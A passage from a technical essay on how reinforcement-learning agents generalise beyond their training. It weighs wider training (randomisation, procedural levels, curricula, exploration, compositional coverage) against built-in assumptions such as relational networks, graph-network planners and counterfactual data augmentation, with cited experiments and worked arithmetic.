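The strongest argument against targeted assumptions is that the theorems above are true but don't matter much. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out that the classic theorems give equal weight to all possible datasets, almost all of which are noise. They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. At most about one in half a million random bit strings has a program even 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data compress far more than that. If nearly all the problems people care about have short descriptions, a learner that prefers short descriptions can do well on nearly all of them, even if it does badly on noise.

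Goldblum and colleagues back this up with experiments. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged the rows into images and trained convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, on them. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the networks learned them well enough for the researchers to prove non-trivial limits on the networks' error on new data. They also found that language models, including untrained ones with random weights, favour simple number sequences over complicated ones, and they note that general-purpose networks have replaced specialised systems in one field after another. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the same history when they refer to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that building in human knowledge loses out in the long run.

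This is a good reply to the claim that no free lunch theorems prove every problem needs its own algorithm. It is less convincing about extrapolation, because the guarantees for the tables concern new examples from the same source as the training data. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish this case from failures on test data of a different kind.

A preference for simplicity also fails to settle the hard choices. In the grid with 10^81 fitting rules, preferring short descriptions eliminates almost all of them. But "friction times gravity", "friction plus gravity minus 1" and "the smaller of the two" are all very short, and their values differ by up to 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5). Which is shortest depends on the language used to write them. In CoinRun, a preference for simplicity may even have caused the failure, since "run to the right" is arguably simpler than "find the coin and go to it".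 Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals partly because those goals rely on simpler features.

Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute that real data are simple. They ask what they are simple relative to, and why anyone should expect this to continue, given that an appeal to past success runs into the meta-learning problem again. Their answer relies on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that predicts by combining every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. They measure prediction error by log loss, which is the number of bits of surprise at what actually happens. For a rival predictor p and data x, they prove that

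loss of the ideal method − loss of p ≤ information that p contains about x and the ideal method lacks,

up to a constant that depends only on the choice of reference computer. A rival can beat the ideal method by a wide margin only if it already contains information about the answer.

No computer can run this method, because doing so would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding for every program whether it ever stops. The result also concerns sequence prediction, where each outcome is revealed before the next prediction, and doesn't directly cover an agent that has to choose actions. Even for prediction, the guarantee can be weak when data are scarce. Suppose the shortest program for a specialised predictor is 1,000 bits long. In the plain version of the method, the ideal learner may lose up to about 1,000 bits more than the specialist in total. That is a negligible thousandth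 of a bit per prediction over a million yes-or-no predictions, but over 500 it guarantees nothing, since tossing a coin for every answer would lose only 500 bits.

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that these constants become large when the ideal method is compared with specialised methods that use background information. They propose giving the ideal method everything its builder already knows, which leaves a specialist with the same knowledge little advantage. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because the builder's knowledge then has to be supplied to the general learner as well as the specialised one. If the builder knows that a block slows at a rate of friction times gravity, for example, a targeted inductive bias is one way to supply that fact.

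Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument proves that no method wins on every problem, but this has no practical consequence until someone specifies which problems actually come up. The claim that no method wins on the problems we meet is a separate, empirical one, and no theorem of this kind could establish it. That claim looks doubtful where training is broad, because broad training leaves few simple rules that fit, and a general learner can then find the right one. It looks much more plausible for an agent with narrow training, like the one that only ever saw the L shape, because several simple rules still fit and a general preference for simplicity doesn't reliably pick the true one. A single training episode at (0.5, 0.5) would be enough to tell the three braking rules apart, but an engineer who can't arrange that episode has to get the answer from another source.

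## Choosing between wider training and a built-in assumption

The choice depends first on whether the engineer can train the agent in the contexts it will meet after deployment, or in similar ones. If she can, wider training is usually better because nobody has to guess how the world behaves outside the training data. If she can't, the agent will still follow some rule in those contexts, so it is better to choose the assumption behind that rule than to leave it to chance.

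The better choice can differ between factors of the same problem, so it makes sense to consider them one by one. A physics simulator can produce any strength of gravity, but it may model wet grass badly, and it can't produce a game mode that nobody has invented yet.

### Ways to widen training

The simplest way to widen training is domain randomisation, training across many different contexts in the hope that they cover the deployment context. The engineer sets a range for each factor, and each episode uses new values sampled at random from those ranges.

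Covering the ranges takes many more training episodes as factors are added. Suppose eight factors matter, and the agent acts well in a context only if it has trained on an episode that falls in the same fifth of every factor's range. Then only about one random episode in 5^8, or 390,625, is close enough to a given deployment context. Neural networks often interpolate better than that, but training will still include few examples of rare combinations.

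Randomisation also makes the learning problem harder, because one policy has to work in every sampled context. Suppose the correct braking force equals a quantity the agent can't observe, and training samples that quantity uniformly between 0.5 and 1. The best single force is 0.75, with an average squared error of about 0.02. If the engineer doubles the width of the range, so that it runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the best single force is 1 and the error quadruples to about 0.08. A policy that can measure the hidden quantity, or infer it from earlier steps, avoids this compromise but has more to learn.

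Procedural generation goes further than randomising numbers by building whole levels with new layouts and objects, though many of these levels may be useless. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks in which the agent drives motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue shape without touching any red ones. Their generator discards levels that an agent would solve by doing nothing, but it has no practical way to detect impossible levels. Most random levels are either trivial or unsolvable.

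Unsupervised environment design tries to reduce this waste. A second program, the teacher, chooses or builds levels that suit the agent's current ability. A teacher that simply looked for levels with low returns would favour impossible ones. Matthews and colleagues used a method that instead ranks levels by learnability,

learnability = p × (1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is zero for levels that the agent always fails or always solves, and highest for levels it solves half the time. Estimating p takes many trial runs, and this method applies only where the same action always has the same effect and each episode ends in plain success or failure. Two older teacher methods brought no improvement over domain randomisation in preliminary experiments on Kinetix, so a teacher isn't automatically worth its cost.

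Data augmentation takes much less effort because it needs no new episodes. The engineer transforms existing observations, for example by recolouring or cropping camera images, and trains the agent on the altered copies too. But Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go* that the engineer must already know that the transformation leaves the right action unchanged. Recolouring boxes is harmless if a robot only has to stack them, but if red marks a fragile box, it teaches the robot to ignore the warning. Data augmentation therefore widens training but also builds in an assumption.

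### What more varied experience buys

An agent can also get more varied experience without new contexts by exploring more of the ones it has. Standard training encourages exploration only until the agent finds a good route. After that, nearly all its experience comes from states along that route.

In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) separate test tasks by whether the agent could have reached their starting states during training. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal in tasks that start in one of those states, because nothing the agent does can take it outside the reachable set. The policy is not guaranteed to be optimal in tasks that start in unreachable states.

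The researchers tested this in a small grid world with four rooms connected by doorways. Each agent trained from 40 starting states and kept all its experience in memory for reuse. Some agents stopped taking random exploratory actions after 50,000 of the 500,000 training steps, while others took gradually fewer of them until the end. Longer exploration hardly changed the training score, but it produced policies that were optimal in more of the reachable states. These policies did better when the researchers moved the agent's starting position. They also did better when the doorways were in places no training task had used, a case the guarantee doesn't cover.

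*Explore-Go* offers an explanation for the second result. It uses a cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre and four training tasks. Each task starts on a different arm and has its own background colour, so along the best routes, colour perfectly predicts which way to go. An agent trained with PPO learned the four tasks but often failed with a new background colour. Weltevrede and colleagues then began each episode with up to eight random moves and trained the agent as usual from there. The agent now met every colour on every arm, so colour no longer predicted the right action, and the agent did significantly better with new colours.

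The same idea had mixed results on Procgen, where the researchers replaced the random moves with a separate agent trained to seek out unfamiliar states. Test scores did not differ significantly from PPO's in 11 of the 16 games, and appeared better in three and slightly worse in two. In the three games where scores appeared better, objects move on their own, so the agent meets varied states even if it hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent didn't explore well. Its steps also use up part of the training budget without training the main policy.

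Extra exploration is a sensible precaution when deployment differs from training mainly in where the agent starts or in irrelevant details that happen to predict the right action during training. It can't make up for contexts missing from training, because an agent trained only at a gravity of 1 will never experience a gravity of 1.5, however thoroughly it explores.

### The case for breadth

Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for general methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and methods that relied on search and learning overtook these programs as computing power became cheaper. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering knowledge instead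 of the knowledge itself.

The history supports Sutton, but in all four of his examples, researchers could turn more computing power into more experience of the deployment conditions. A chess or Go program can play as many games as its hardware allows under exactly the rules it will face in a match. Speech and vision researchers could collect huge numbers of recordings and photographs like those their systems would later process. The lesson is much weaker for an engineer who can't obtain that experience. Sutton also acknowledged that modern vision networks retain some built-in structure, including convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image.

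The most direct way to test wider training is to train one agent on an enormous range of tasks. DeepMind did this in 2021 with XLand, a three-dimensional simulated world with procedurally generated games, and tested its agents on games that people had designed. In 2023 it followed with AdA, an agent with memory that could improve at an unfamiliar task over a few attempts without changing its network's weights.

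Kinetix continues this work with publicly available code. Matthews and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 5 billion steps on random levels, then tested them on 74 handmade levels, grouped as small, medium or large by the number of parts in the scene. The agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones without having trained on them. On large levels, performance rose slowly and unevenly. Matthews and colleagues suggest that larger random levels are more often impossible, so the agents get less useful experience.

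Broadly trained agents sometimes solved levels that agents trained directly on them could not. In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained on that level alone never reached the target in a billion steps. The broadly trained agent solved it about 5% of the time before any training on it, often enough that a little further training made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only 2 of the 74 levels, and the extra training means the final result is not zero-shot generalisation.

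These results show that broad training works, but they provide little evidence about extrapolation over a factor, because every handmade level lies within the range of levels that the random generator could produce. The agent also has a built-in assumption, despite its very broad training. Its network receives the shapes in a scene as an unordered set, so it doesn't have to learn that their order is irrelevant. The network then passes information between connected shapes, much as the relational networks in the next section do.

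### How many combinations training has to cover

It is less obvious whether an engineer needs a special architecture when training includes every part but leaves out most combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, using ordinary neural networks with no structure designed for combining parts.

Redhardt and colleagues' main experiment uses a collection of modules, each of which is a table of numbers. To create a task, they choose a few modules, multiply each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and add them up. The sum gives the weights of a small network, which a larger network, the student, has to imitate. The student receives an input and a description of the task, such as the list of chosen modules. The researchers trained students on some of the tasks and scored their predictions of the outputs on the rest, where 1 is a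 perfect score.

Students often generalised well to tasks outside their training set. With 16 modules and up to three per task, they scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on those tasks across six ways of describing a task, including instructions in words and a few examples. Performance improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger students. Redhardt and colleagues withheld between 12.5% and 99% of tasks in one set of experiments, and up to 99.9% in another. The number of training tasks needed to score above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

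No fixed percentage of the combinations is therefore enough in general. If we ignore the strengths, 16 modules taken three at a time give 560 combinations, and 1% of that is five or six. But if every module has to appear and shared modules have to link all the tasks together, at least eight tasks are needed, because the first covers three modules and each further linked task adds at most two. With 32 modules taken six at a time, there are 906,192 combinations, and 1% is more than 9,000, while seven tasks are enough to link all the modules. These minimums aren't estimates of how much data a network needs, but they show that the same percentage can be too small for one problem and far above the minimum for another.

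*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar pattern for robots that learn to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robots always trained on a third of the possible commands. With 180 possible commands, their success rate on untrained commands was 85.1%, but with 48 it was 29%. Each verb appeared in an average of ten training commands in the larger set and four in the smaller one.

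The links between training tasks matter as well as their number. Redhardt and colleagues found that performance suffered if one module never appeared in training, or if training split the modules into two groups and never mixed them. The second problem also arose earlier, when training paired low friction only with low gravity and high friction only with high gravity. A bigger network can't fix it. Using a few modules much more often than the others did no harm, but performance dropped noticeably if a few modules were very rare.

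Other experiments also suggest that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise two properties, such as colour and shape. Training on more colours, shapes and pairings helped the classifiers with unseen combinations, but adding images of the same combinations didn't. They proved that two combinations per value can be enough if the network represents an image as a sum of one part for each property. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 pairs. But the networks developed this additive representation only when the training data was highly diverse. Large datasets can still lack diversity. A collection of 400 million web images contained few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple".

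There is less agreement about model size. *COGITAO* (2025) compared models with 1, 5 and 25 million parameters on its visual reasoning puzzles and found that larger models were not significantly better on unseen combinations. This shows that a larger network alone doesn't reliably help, but it doesn't contradict the finding that more varied tasks help, because all the models trained on 100,000 examples. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) measured how much data language models needed for tasks that require several steps of lookup as the vocabulary grew from 50 to 200 symbols. On the simplest task, the amount of data needed grew roughly as the vocabulary size to the power of 2.1 to 2.3, so four times as many symbols required around 20 times as much data. The exponent was about the same for a model with 1.5 billion parameters as for one with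 68 million.

Redhardt and colleagues also repeated their experiments in a grid world where each task combines several preferences into one reward. Networks chose the right action in unseen combinations 92% of the time with the simpler task descriptions and 82% to 84% of the time with two that were more convoluted. This is the closest their work comes to reinforcement learning, but the networks learned from examples of correct actions rather than by trial and error. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that they could control coverage only because they had built the tasks themselves. Engineers working with real data rarely know what the modules are.

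This is good evidence that an engineer facing new combinations of familiar values should try wider training coverage before designing a special architecture. It offers no comparable support for values outside the trained range, and these networks fail on modules that never appear in training.

### When the deployment contexts are out of reach

If the engineer can't sample a deployment context, she needs an assumption that holds both there and in training. A pattern in the training data isn't enough. In CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, but nothing about the game required this. Better assumptions come from physics, the design of the equipment or the definition of the task. For example, an engineer who has read a robot's camera software may know that it lists objects in arbitrary order.

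The kind of extrapolation narrows down the candidates.

| What is new in deployment | Candidate assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, textures or backgrounds | Appearance doesn't affect the right action | Colour carries information, such as a warning |
| Familiar values in new combinations | Each factor contributes separately | The factors interact |
| More objects than in training | Objects of one kind follow the same rules, as in relational networks | Crowding changes the task |
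| Rotated or mirrored scenes | The right action rotates or flips with the scene, as in equivariant networks | Gravity or the robot's own shape favours one direction |
| Gravity, friction or mass beyond the trained range | A known physical law still holds, or the first few steps reveal the new value | The system changes regime, as when a wheel starts to slip |
| Longer tasks or new sequences of steps | Each step works the same way wherever it occurs | An early step changes what a later one requires |
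| Goals that training never included | Similar descriptions call for similar behaviour, as with pretrained language models | The wording hides an important difference |

The first row covers substitutivity, the linguists' term for the ability to handle a replacement that doesn't change the meaning. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a block-stacking agent that treats blocks of a new colour like any others, since colour doesn't affect the physics. The true assumption that colour is irrelevant makes this case easy, even though it is extrapolation along a cardinal factor, supposedly the hardest kind. A new game mode with unknown rules is also a new cardinal value, but no assumption in the table helps with it unless the agent receives a description of the mode or can learn its effects within the episode.

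### Where to put the assumption, and how firmly

Once the engineer has chosen an assumption, she can put it in several places. Take the assumption that a box's colour doesn't matter.

- In the architecture, she can remove colour from the network's input.
- In the loss, the quantity that training minimises, she can add a penalty whenever the policy acts differently on two images that differ only in box colour.
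- In generated data, she can recolour the boxes at random.
- In a built-in planner, she can have a separate program plan the order of moves from the boxes' positions alone, and use the learned policy only to carry out each move.

Adaptation within the episode helps when the engineer doesn't know a value but assumes that it will stay constant and that the agent can infer it from experience, as a robot can infer friction when it first brakes. The context-inferring agent of Ndir and colleagues adapts this way. It has to act before it has inferred the value, so its first actions must be safe under any plausible one.

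The place largely determines whether the bias is hard or soft. A hard bias makes violations impossible to represent: a network that never receives colour can't respond to it. A soft bias only makes violations less preferred, and the agent can still learn them if the data are clear enough. Penalties and generated data are usually soft. The penalty's strength is a number λ in

total loss = task loss + λ × average violation of the assumption.

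It's tempting to regard a soft bias as the safe choice, since data can correct it. But the correction happens only where there are data. Suppose the assumption predicts a braking force a in some context, and the agent has trained on n episodes there, in which the correct force averaged x. If training minimises the total squared error plus λ times the squared distance from a, the learned force is

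(n × x + λ × a) / (n + λ).

With λ = 10, ten episodes move the force halfway from the assumption to the data, and 990 episodes move it 99% of the way. With no episodes, the force is exactly a, however small λ is. A soft bias can therefore be as binding as a hard one in contexts where the agent has to extrapolate.

This calculation treats each context separately. A neural network shares its weights between contexts, so what it learns about violations in training can carry over to deployment. This helps only if violations show up in training. The additive rule for braking makes no errors anywhere on the L shape, so training there would provide no evidence against a soft preference for the rule.

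A hard bias is better when the assumption is exactly true by design, because it holds in every context and leaves the agent less to learn. A soft bias learned from generated data may not hold far beyond that data. After training on three background colours, Cherepanov and colleagues' agent still succeeded less often on new ones, whereas a policy that never sees the background would be unaffected. A soft bias is better when the assumption is only roughly true and the training contexts are varied enough to expose the exceptions. If the assumption is doubtful and training can't expose its failures, a soft bias gives little protection, and the engineer's effort is better spent collecting even a few episodes from the missing contexts.

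### A warehouse robot with too many boxes

Suppose a robot has trained on jobs in which it collects up to five boxes from a warehouse floor and delivers them to a loading dock. Its owner now wants it to handle jobs with twelve.

The number of boxes is an ordinal factor, and twelve is outside the trained range, but other things change with it. If each delivery uses 10% of the battery, a five-box job ends with the battery half full, while a twelve-box job needs 120% of a charge, so the robot will have to recharge in the middle of a job, which it has never done. Twelve boxes may also block an aisle that five could not.

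If the engineer has a good simulator, adding boxes is easy, and she should widen training, perhaps to 15 boxes so that twelve isn't at the edge of the training range. The main drawback is harder optimisation. Suppose the robot gets a reward only for completing a whole job, and early in training it delivers each box successfully 30% of the time, independently of the others. It completes about one five-box job in 400 and one twelve-box job in two million, so it learns almost nothing from long jobs. A teacher that ranks jobs by learnability would start with single boxes, which score 0.21, against 0.002 for five boxes and practically zero for twelve. Once the robot delivers 95% of boxes, the order reverses, with single boxes scoring 0.05, five-box jobs 0.18 and twelve-box jobs 0.25. The teacher then moves on to the long jobs without anyone scheduling the change.

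Now suppose that there is no adequate simulator and the robot trains in a hall with room for only five boxes. The engineer needs assumptions that still hold with twelve. The order in which the sensors list the boxes is irrelevant by design, so she can make that a hard bias by using a network that treats the boxes as a set. The assumption that the robot's next move depends only on nearby boxes is just roughly true, but she can still use it through a planner that picks the next box and shows the policy at most the five nearest ones. Each decision then looks like one from training, as long as the other boxes don't block the route. She shouldn't assume that boxes never get in each other's way, because a fuller floor might change that. The planner needs a map of all twelve boxes to check for blocked aisles.

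The engineer doesn't need a built-in assumption for the battery, because she can start some of the five-box jobs with it nearly empty and train the robot to recharge in the hall she already has.

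## New numbers and combinations of objects

A warehouse robot that trains with five boxes and then has to collect twelve needs a network that can treat the boxes as a set. Such a network relies on three assumptions. The first is that a scene consists of separate objects, and the order in which a sensor lists them doesn't matter. The second is that the same rule applies to every object of a kind, or to every pair, so what the robot learns about one box holds for the others. The third is that most objects don't affect each other at any given moment. For example, pushing a box in one aisle doesn't move the boxes in other aisles.

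Researchers call a network relational if it computes something for each pair or group of related objects, and a system object-centric if it represents a scene object by object. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) trace the relational approach back more than 20 years, to programs that described a state with statements such as "block A is above block B", so a rule about A and B could also apply to C and D. Zambaldi and colleagues wanted a neural network to learn the relations itself.

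### Why a network can accept twelve boxes after training on five

Suppose three numbers describe each box: two coordinates and a weight. An ordinary network for five boxes has 15 inputs, but twelve boxes produce 36 numbers. If the engineer provided 36 inputs from the start and filled the unused ones with zeros, training on five boxes would leave the connections from the last 21 inputs at their random starting values, because training can't adjust a connection whose input is always zero.

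A relational network applies the same small network to every box and pools the outputs, called messages, into a single result. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses each box's mass in kilograms as its message.

| Pooling | Five boxes of 3 kg | Twelve boxes of 3 kg | Eleven boxes of 3 kg and one of 9 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 36 | 42 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 9 |

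All three kinds of pooling accept any number of boxes, but they preserve different information. The sum reflects the total work, which the robot needs to plan a recharge. But if no sum in training exceeded 15, the layers that receive a 36 have to extrapolate. The average stays within its trained range but can't distinguish five boxes from twelve. It also dilutes exceptions. One 9 kg box raises the average by 1.2 among five boxes and by only 0.5 among twelve. The maximum picks out the heavy box regardless of how many others there are, but doesn't show how many there are.

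Many relational networks pool by attention, which is a weighted average. The network gives each object a score s for its relevance, and the object's share of the average is

share = exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over all objects).

If the relevant object scores 3 and the rest score 0, softmax attention gives it 83% of the weight among five objects, 65% among twelve and 17% among a hundred. Larger gaps between scores would prevent this drop, but training on five objects does little to produce them.

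To handle interactions, the network computes a message for every ordered pair of objects, applying the same rule to each of the 20 pairs among five objects or the 132 among twelve. Repeating this step passes information along chains of objects, so after two rounds a box's representation reflects its neighbours' neighbours. The network can therefore produce an output for any number of objects, but experiments are needed to show whether that output is good.

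### Box-World and lava rivers

Zambaldi and colleagues tested their relational agent in Box-World, a 12 × 12 room of coloured pixels. The agent picks up a key, opens the box whose lock has the key's colour, takes the next key from inside, and continues until it reaches a gem. Each key works only once, and opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable. The relational agent used attention between all positions in the image. A control agent instead had extra convolutional layers, which relate only nearby positions. Both agents trained on levels that required opening one to four boxes.

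| Levels | Relational agent solved | Control agent solved |
|---|---|---|
| One to four boxes, as in training | over 98% | under 75% |
| Six boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| Eight or ten boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Key and lock pairings never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

These differences are large for both new numbers and new combinations of objects, but they come from a favourable case. Each key had the same colour as its lock, so one simple comparison covered every pairing, and the withheld pairings had appeared in training on branches that led nowhere. The network also treated every position in the room as an entity, including empty ones. In a room of fixed size, a longer chain of boxes doesn't change how many entities the attention averages over, so the test avoids the dilution problem.

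The advantage was much less consistent in seven small games based on StarCraft II, where the researchers scored the agents on the same games used for training. The relational agent averaged 303 against the control's 295 in one game and 736 against 602 in another, but scored lower in a third, with 4,906 against 5,055.

Zambaldi and colleagues let the network learn which objects are related, but an engineer can also specify the relations. *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) uses hand-written rules to label pairs of grid cells with relations such as "adjacent", "aligned" and "left of". Each label has its own weights, and each cell averages the messages that arrive under the same label. If the rules cover only the eight neighbouring cells, the result is almost exactly a standard convolution. Labels such as "left of" also connect distant cells in a single step.

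In the main test of extrapolation for Grid-to-Graph, an agent crosses a room with lava rivers, each of which has a gap. The agents trained with two rivers, where they all scored about 0.96, and then faced three. With three rivers, a convolutional agent scored 0.790, while the Grid-to-Graph agent scored 0.942. A Neural Logic Machine, another relational design that receives the same relations as input data, scored 0.918.

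Jiang and colleagues then replaced the gaps with a pair of teleporting portals, which were absent from training, and gave the two relational agents the correct new relations between cells. Grid-to-Graph scored only 0.096 and the Neural Logic Machine only 0.158, against 0.040 for a convolutional agent that had no information about the portals. The correct relations helped slightly, though Jiang and colleagues describe the outcome as successful generalisation.

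The two relational designs also differed sharply from each other, so knowing that a network is relational is not enough to predict how well it will do. In another game, the agent had to work out which weapon defeats which monster from a list of facts that changed every episode. Both designs won 93.0% of games in rooms of the training size when the facts linked weapons to monsters directly. When the agent had to combine several facts, Grid-to-Graph won 86.3% and the Neural Logic Machine won 21.0%.

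### Planning problems with hundreds of objects

Classical planning is a more demanding test because the experimenter can increase the number of objects at will. The agent receives the state as a list of facts, such as "block 3 is on block 2", and a goal in the same form. A domain such as Blocksworld fixes the kinds of facts and actions, while each instance has its own objects, starting state and goal.

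In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2023), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained a graph neural network on small instances from ten such domains. The network represents each object with 64 numbers and, in each of 30 rounds, passes messages between the objects mentioned in each true fact. Because the available actions change with the objects, the policy scores possible next states instead of actions.

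One version of the method solved 193 of 220 larger test instances when it always took the most probable step and avoided states it had already visited. After training with up to seven blocks, it solved every instance with 8 to 17 blocks. After training with up to nine balls to carry between rooms, it solved every instance with 12 to 50 balls. A lift controller trained with up to eight floors and five passengers managed buildings with up to 59 floors and 29 passengers.

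Results were worse in four domains, and Ståhlberg and colleagues looked for the reason in each before trying other algorithms. Part of the reason is that a network of this kind cannot express some distinctions. For example, six identical robots, each with a radio link to two others, might form one ring of six or two separate rings of three. In both cases every robot starts with the same numbers and receives the same two messages, so all six still have identical numbers after every round. No matter how much training it gets, the network gives the same output for both arrangements, even though an order can reach all six robots only in the single ring.

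Roughly, these networks can compute only properties that can be stated while keeping track of two objects at a time. The exact limit is first-order logic with two variables and counting. In Logistics, a domain where trucks and planes deliver packages, the right action depends on whether the vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city, which involves three objects at once. The number of rounds also limits the networks, because information travels one link per round. In a domain where an agent collects rewards on a grid, the nearest reward was sometimes too far away for the agent to head towards it.

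The other difficulty is a conflict between optimal and general policies. Putting all the blocks on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up solves any Blocksworld problem, with any number of blocks, but often wastes moves. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. Standard reinforcement learning penalizes the agent for every step, which pushes it towards shortest plans. In some domains, a compact network can't produce such plans for instances of every size.

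Logistics has both problems, and Ståhlberg and colleagues fixed them one at a time. The original policy solved 8 of 22 instances. Adding facts about whether each package was in the right city raised coverage to 91%, but the plans were about 4.5 times as long as optimal ones. The researchers then rewarded the agent for reaching the goal without going in circles, instead of for speed. Coverage rose to 100%, and the plans were only 11% longer than optimal. These results are persuasive because each change followed from a diagnosis. But the conflict doesn't always cause trouble. The unmodified policy surprised the researchers by solving all the Blocksworld tests, and its plans were almost exactly optimal wherever they could check.

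In Spanner, where an agent collects spanners on its way to tighten nuts, the policy failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training. The network is expressive enough for this task, but Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that training included too few dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer succeed. A version that calculated exact state values solved every instance. A failure with more objects can therefore come from the training experience as well as from the architecture.

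Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, changed how the agent gets its experience. An agent that explores one action at a time rarely reaches the goal in a long puzzle, so it rarely gets anything to learn from. Their method explores many partial plans at once and always extends the one with the highest value of

(return so far) + 2 × (network's estimate of the return still to come).

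The agent loses one point per step. A completed plan shows what return is achievable from each state along it. The network uses these returns to improve its estimates, which then guide the next search. After training, the network can also act without search by taking the action it rates highest.

The table shows the share of 90 test instances solved in six of the ten domains from a 2023 planning competition. LAMA is a conventional planner that doesn't learn. The AlphaZero-style agent used the same relational network but trained on a search that looks ahead from the current state.

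| Domain | Most objects in training / test | Learned policy, no search | Learned estimates with search | AlphaZero-style agent | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 / 488 | 100% | 79% | 31% | 61% |
| Spanner | 28 / 833 | 100% | 27% | 73% | 33% |
| Miconic (lifts) | 21 / 681 | 100% | 98% | 28% | 100% |
| Transport | 34 / 453 | 73% | 57% | 0% | 77% |
| Satellite | 27 / 596 | 61% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
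| Rovers | 28 / 596 | 24% | 11% | 0% | 79% |

Few other experiments extrapolate as far over an ordinal factor as from 29 blocks to 488. The AlphaZero-style results show that the architecture alone isn't enough to achieve this, since the same network with different experience solved less than a third of the Blocksworld instances. Aichmüller and colleagues caution that a larger search budget might have improved those results.

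Searching with the learned estimates did worse than acting on them directly, partly because there can be so many actions to consider. The hardest instance in one domain starts with more than 46 million. Aichmüller and colleagues also found that on larger instances the network still ranked the actions within a state well, but its estimates for different states were no longer comparable. This affects search more because search has to compare states, while acting directly requires only the ranking within the current state.

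Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the weak results in Rovers and Satellite to limits on what graph networks can express. LAMA doesn't use a network, so it doesn't have these limits.

All these planning agents also had two large advantages over a robot. They received an exact list of objects and facts, and they had a correct model of what every action would do.

### Generating combinations that never occurred

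An engineer who assumes that most objects don't affect each other at a given moment can create training data for unseen combinations. For example, a robot's records might include one step in which it pushes box A while box B stands by the dock, and another in which it pushes A somewhere else while B stands in a far aisle. If B has no effect on A in either step, the engineer can swap B's positions between them to get two steps that never happened but obey the same physics. With 1,000 recorded steps and two independent parts, swapping can produce up to a million combinations. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) introduced this method.

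Exchanging recorded parts works only if the parts are completely separate. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction by adding a learned model. For each part of the scene, the engineer specifies its parents, which are the objects and actions that influence its next state. Different parts may share parents, as when one gripper can move either of two boxes. The method then has three steps.

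1. Generate new combinations of states and actions, if possible ones that matter for the intended task.
2. Predict what happens next with a model that predicts each part from its parents alone.
3. Train the policy on the predicted steps, usually together with the real ones.

Pitis and colleagues give the example of an American driver who hires a car in Britain. The driver has mostly driven on the right and only a little on the left. A model that separates the relevant influences can combine the two kinds of experience to represent driving on the left in a city, which the driver has never done.

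They also prove how much data the assumption saves. Let there be |S| states and |A| actions, and let the scene split into k parts in one of m possible patterns of influence. Leaving out constants, a logarithmic factor and the required accuracy, the number of samples needed to learn the dynamics is

- |S|² × |A| without the assumption;
- m × k² × (|S|² × |A| / m²)^(1/k) with it.

Three objects with 100 possible positions each give a million states. With eight actions and eight patterns, the first formula gives eight trillion and the second gives 360,000. In large enough problems, the second number is smaller than the number of possible state-action pairs, so the model must predict correctly for pairs it was not trained on.

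Pitis and colleagues use a game of pool to explain why the policy can't exploit the same independence directly. When the balls are far apart, each one's next position depends on that ball alone, but a good shot depends on where all the balls are, because they may collide later. Since objects that rarely interact in one step can affect each other over many, their method assumes independence only within single steps and leaves the policy to learn the long-range consequences from the generated data. In a robot manipulation task outside the range of the recorded data, an agent trained this way succeeded where standard methods for learning from recorded data failed.

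The assumption fails when many objects interact at once. In the opening shot of a pool game, the balls are packed together and almost every ball's movement depends on the others. The scene then has a single part (k = 1), and with one pattern the two formulas are identical, so the assumption gives no advantage. If the engineer wrongly assumes that the objects are still independent, the method also produces false training data. An exchange could put two boxes in the same place, or show the robot pushing one box through another. The method relies on the engineer to specify what influences what. Pitis and colleagues regard finding the objects, and learning which of them affect each other, as open problems.

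### What familiar scenes leave undecided

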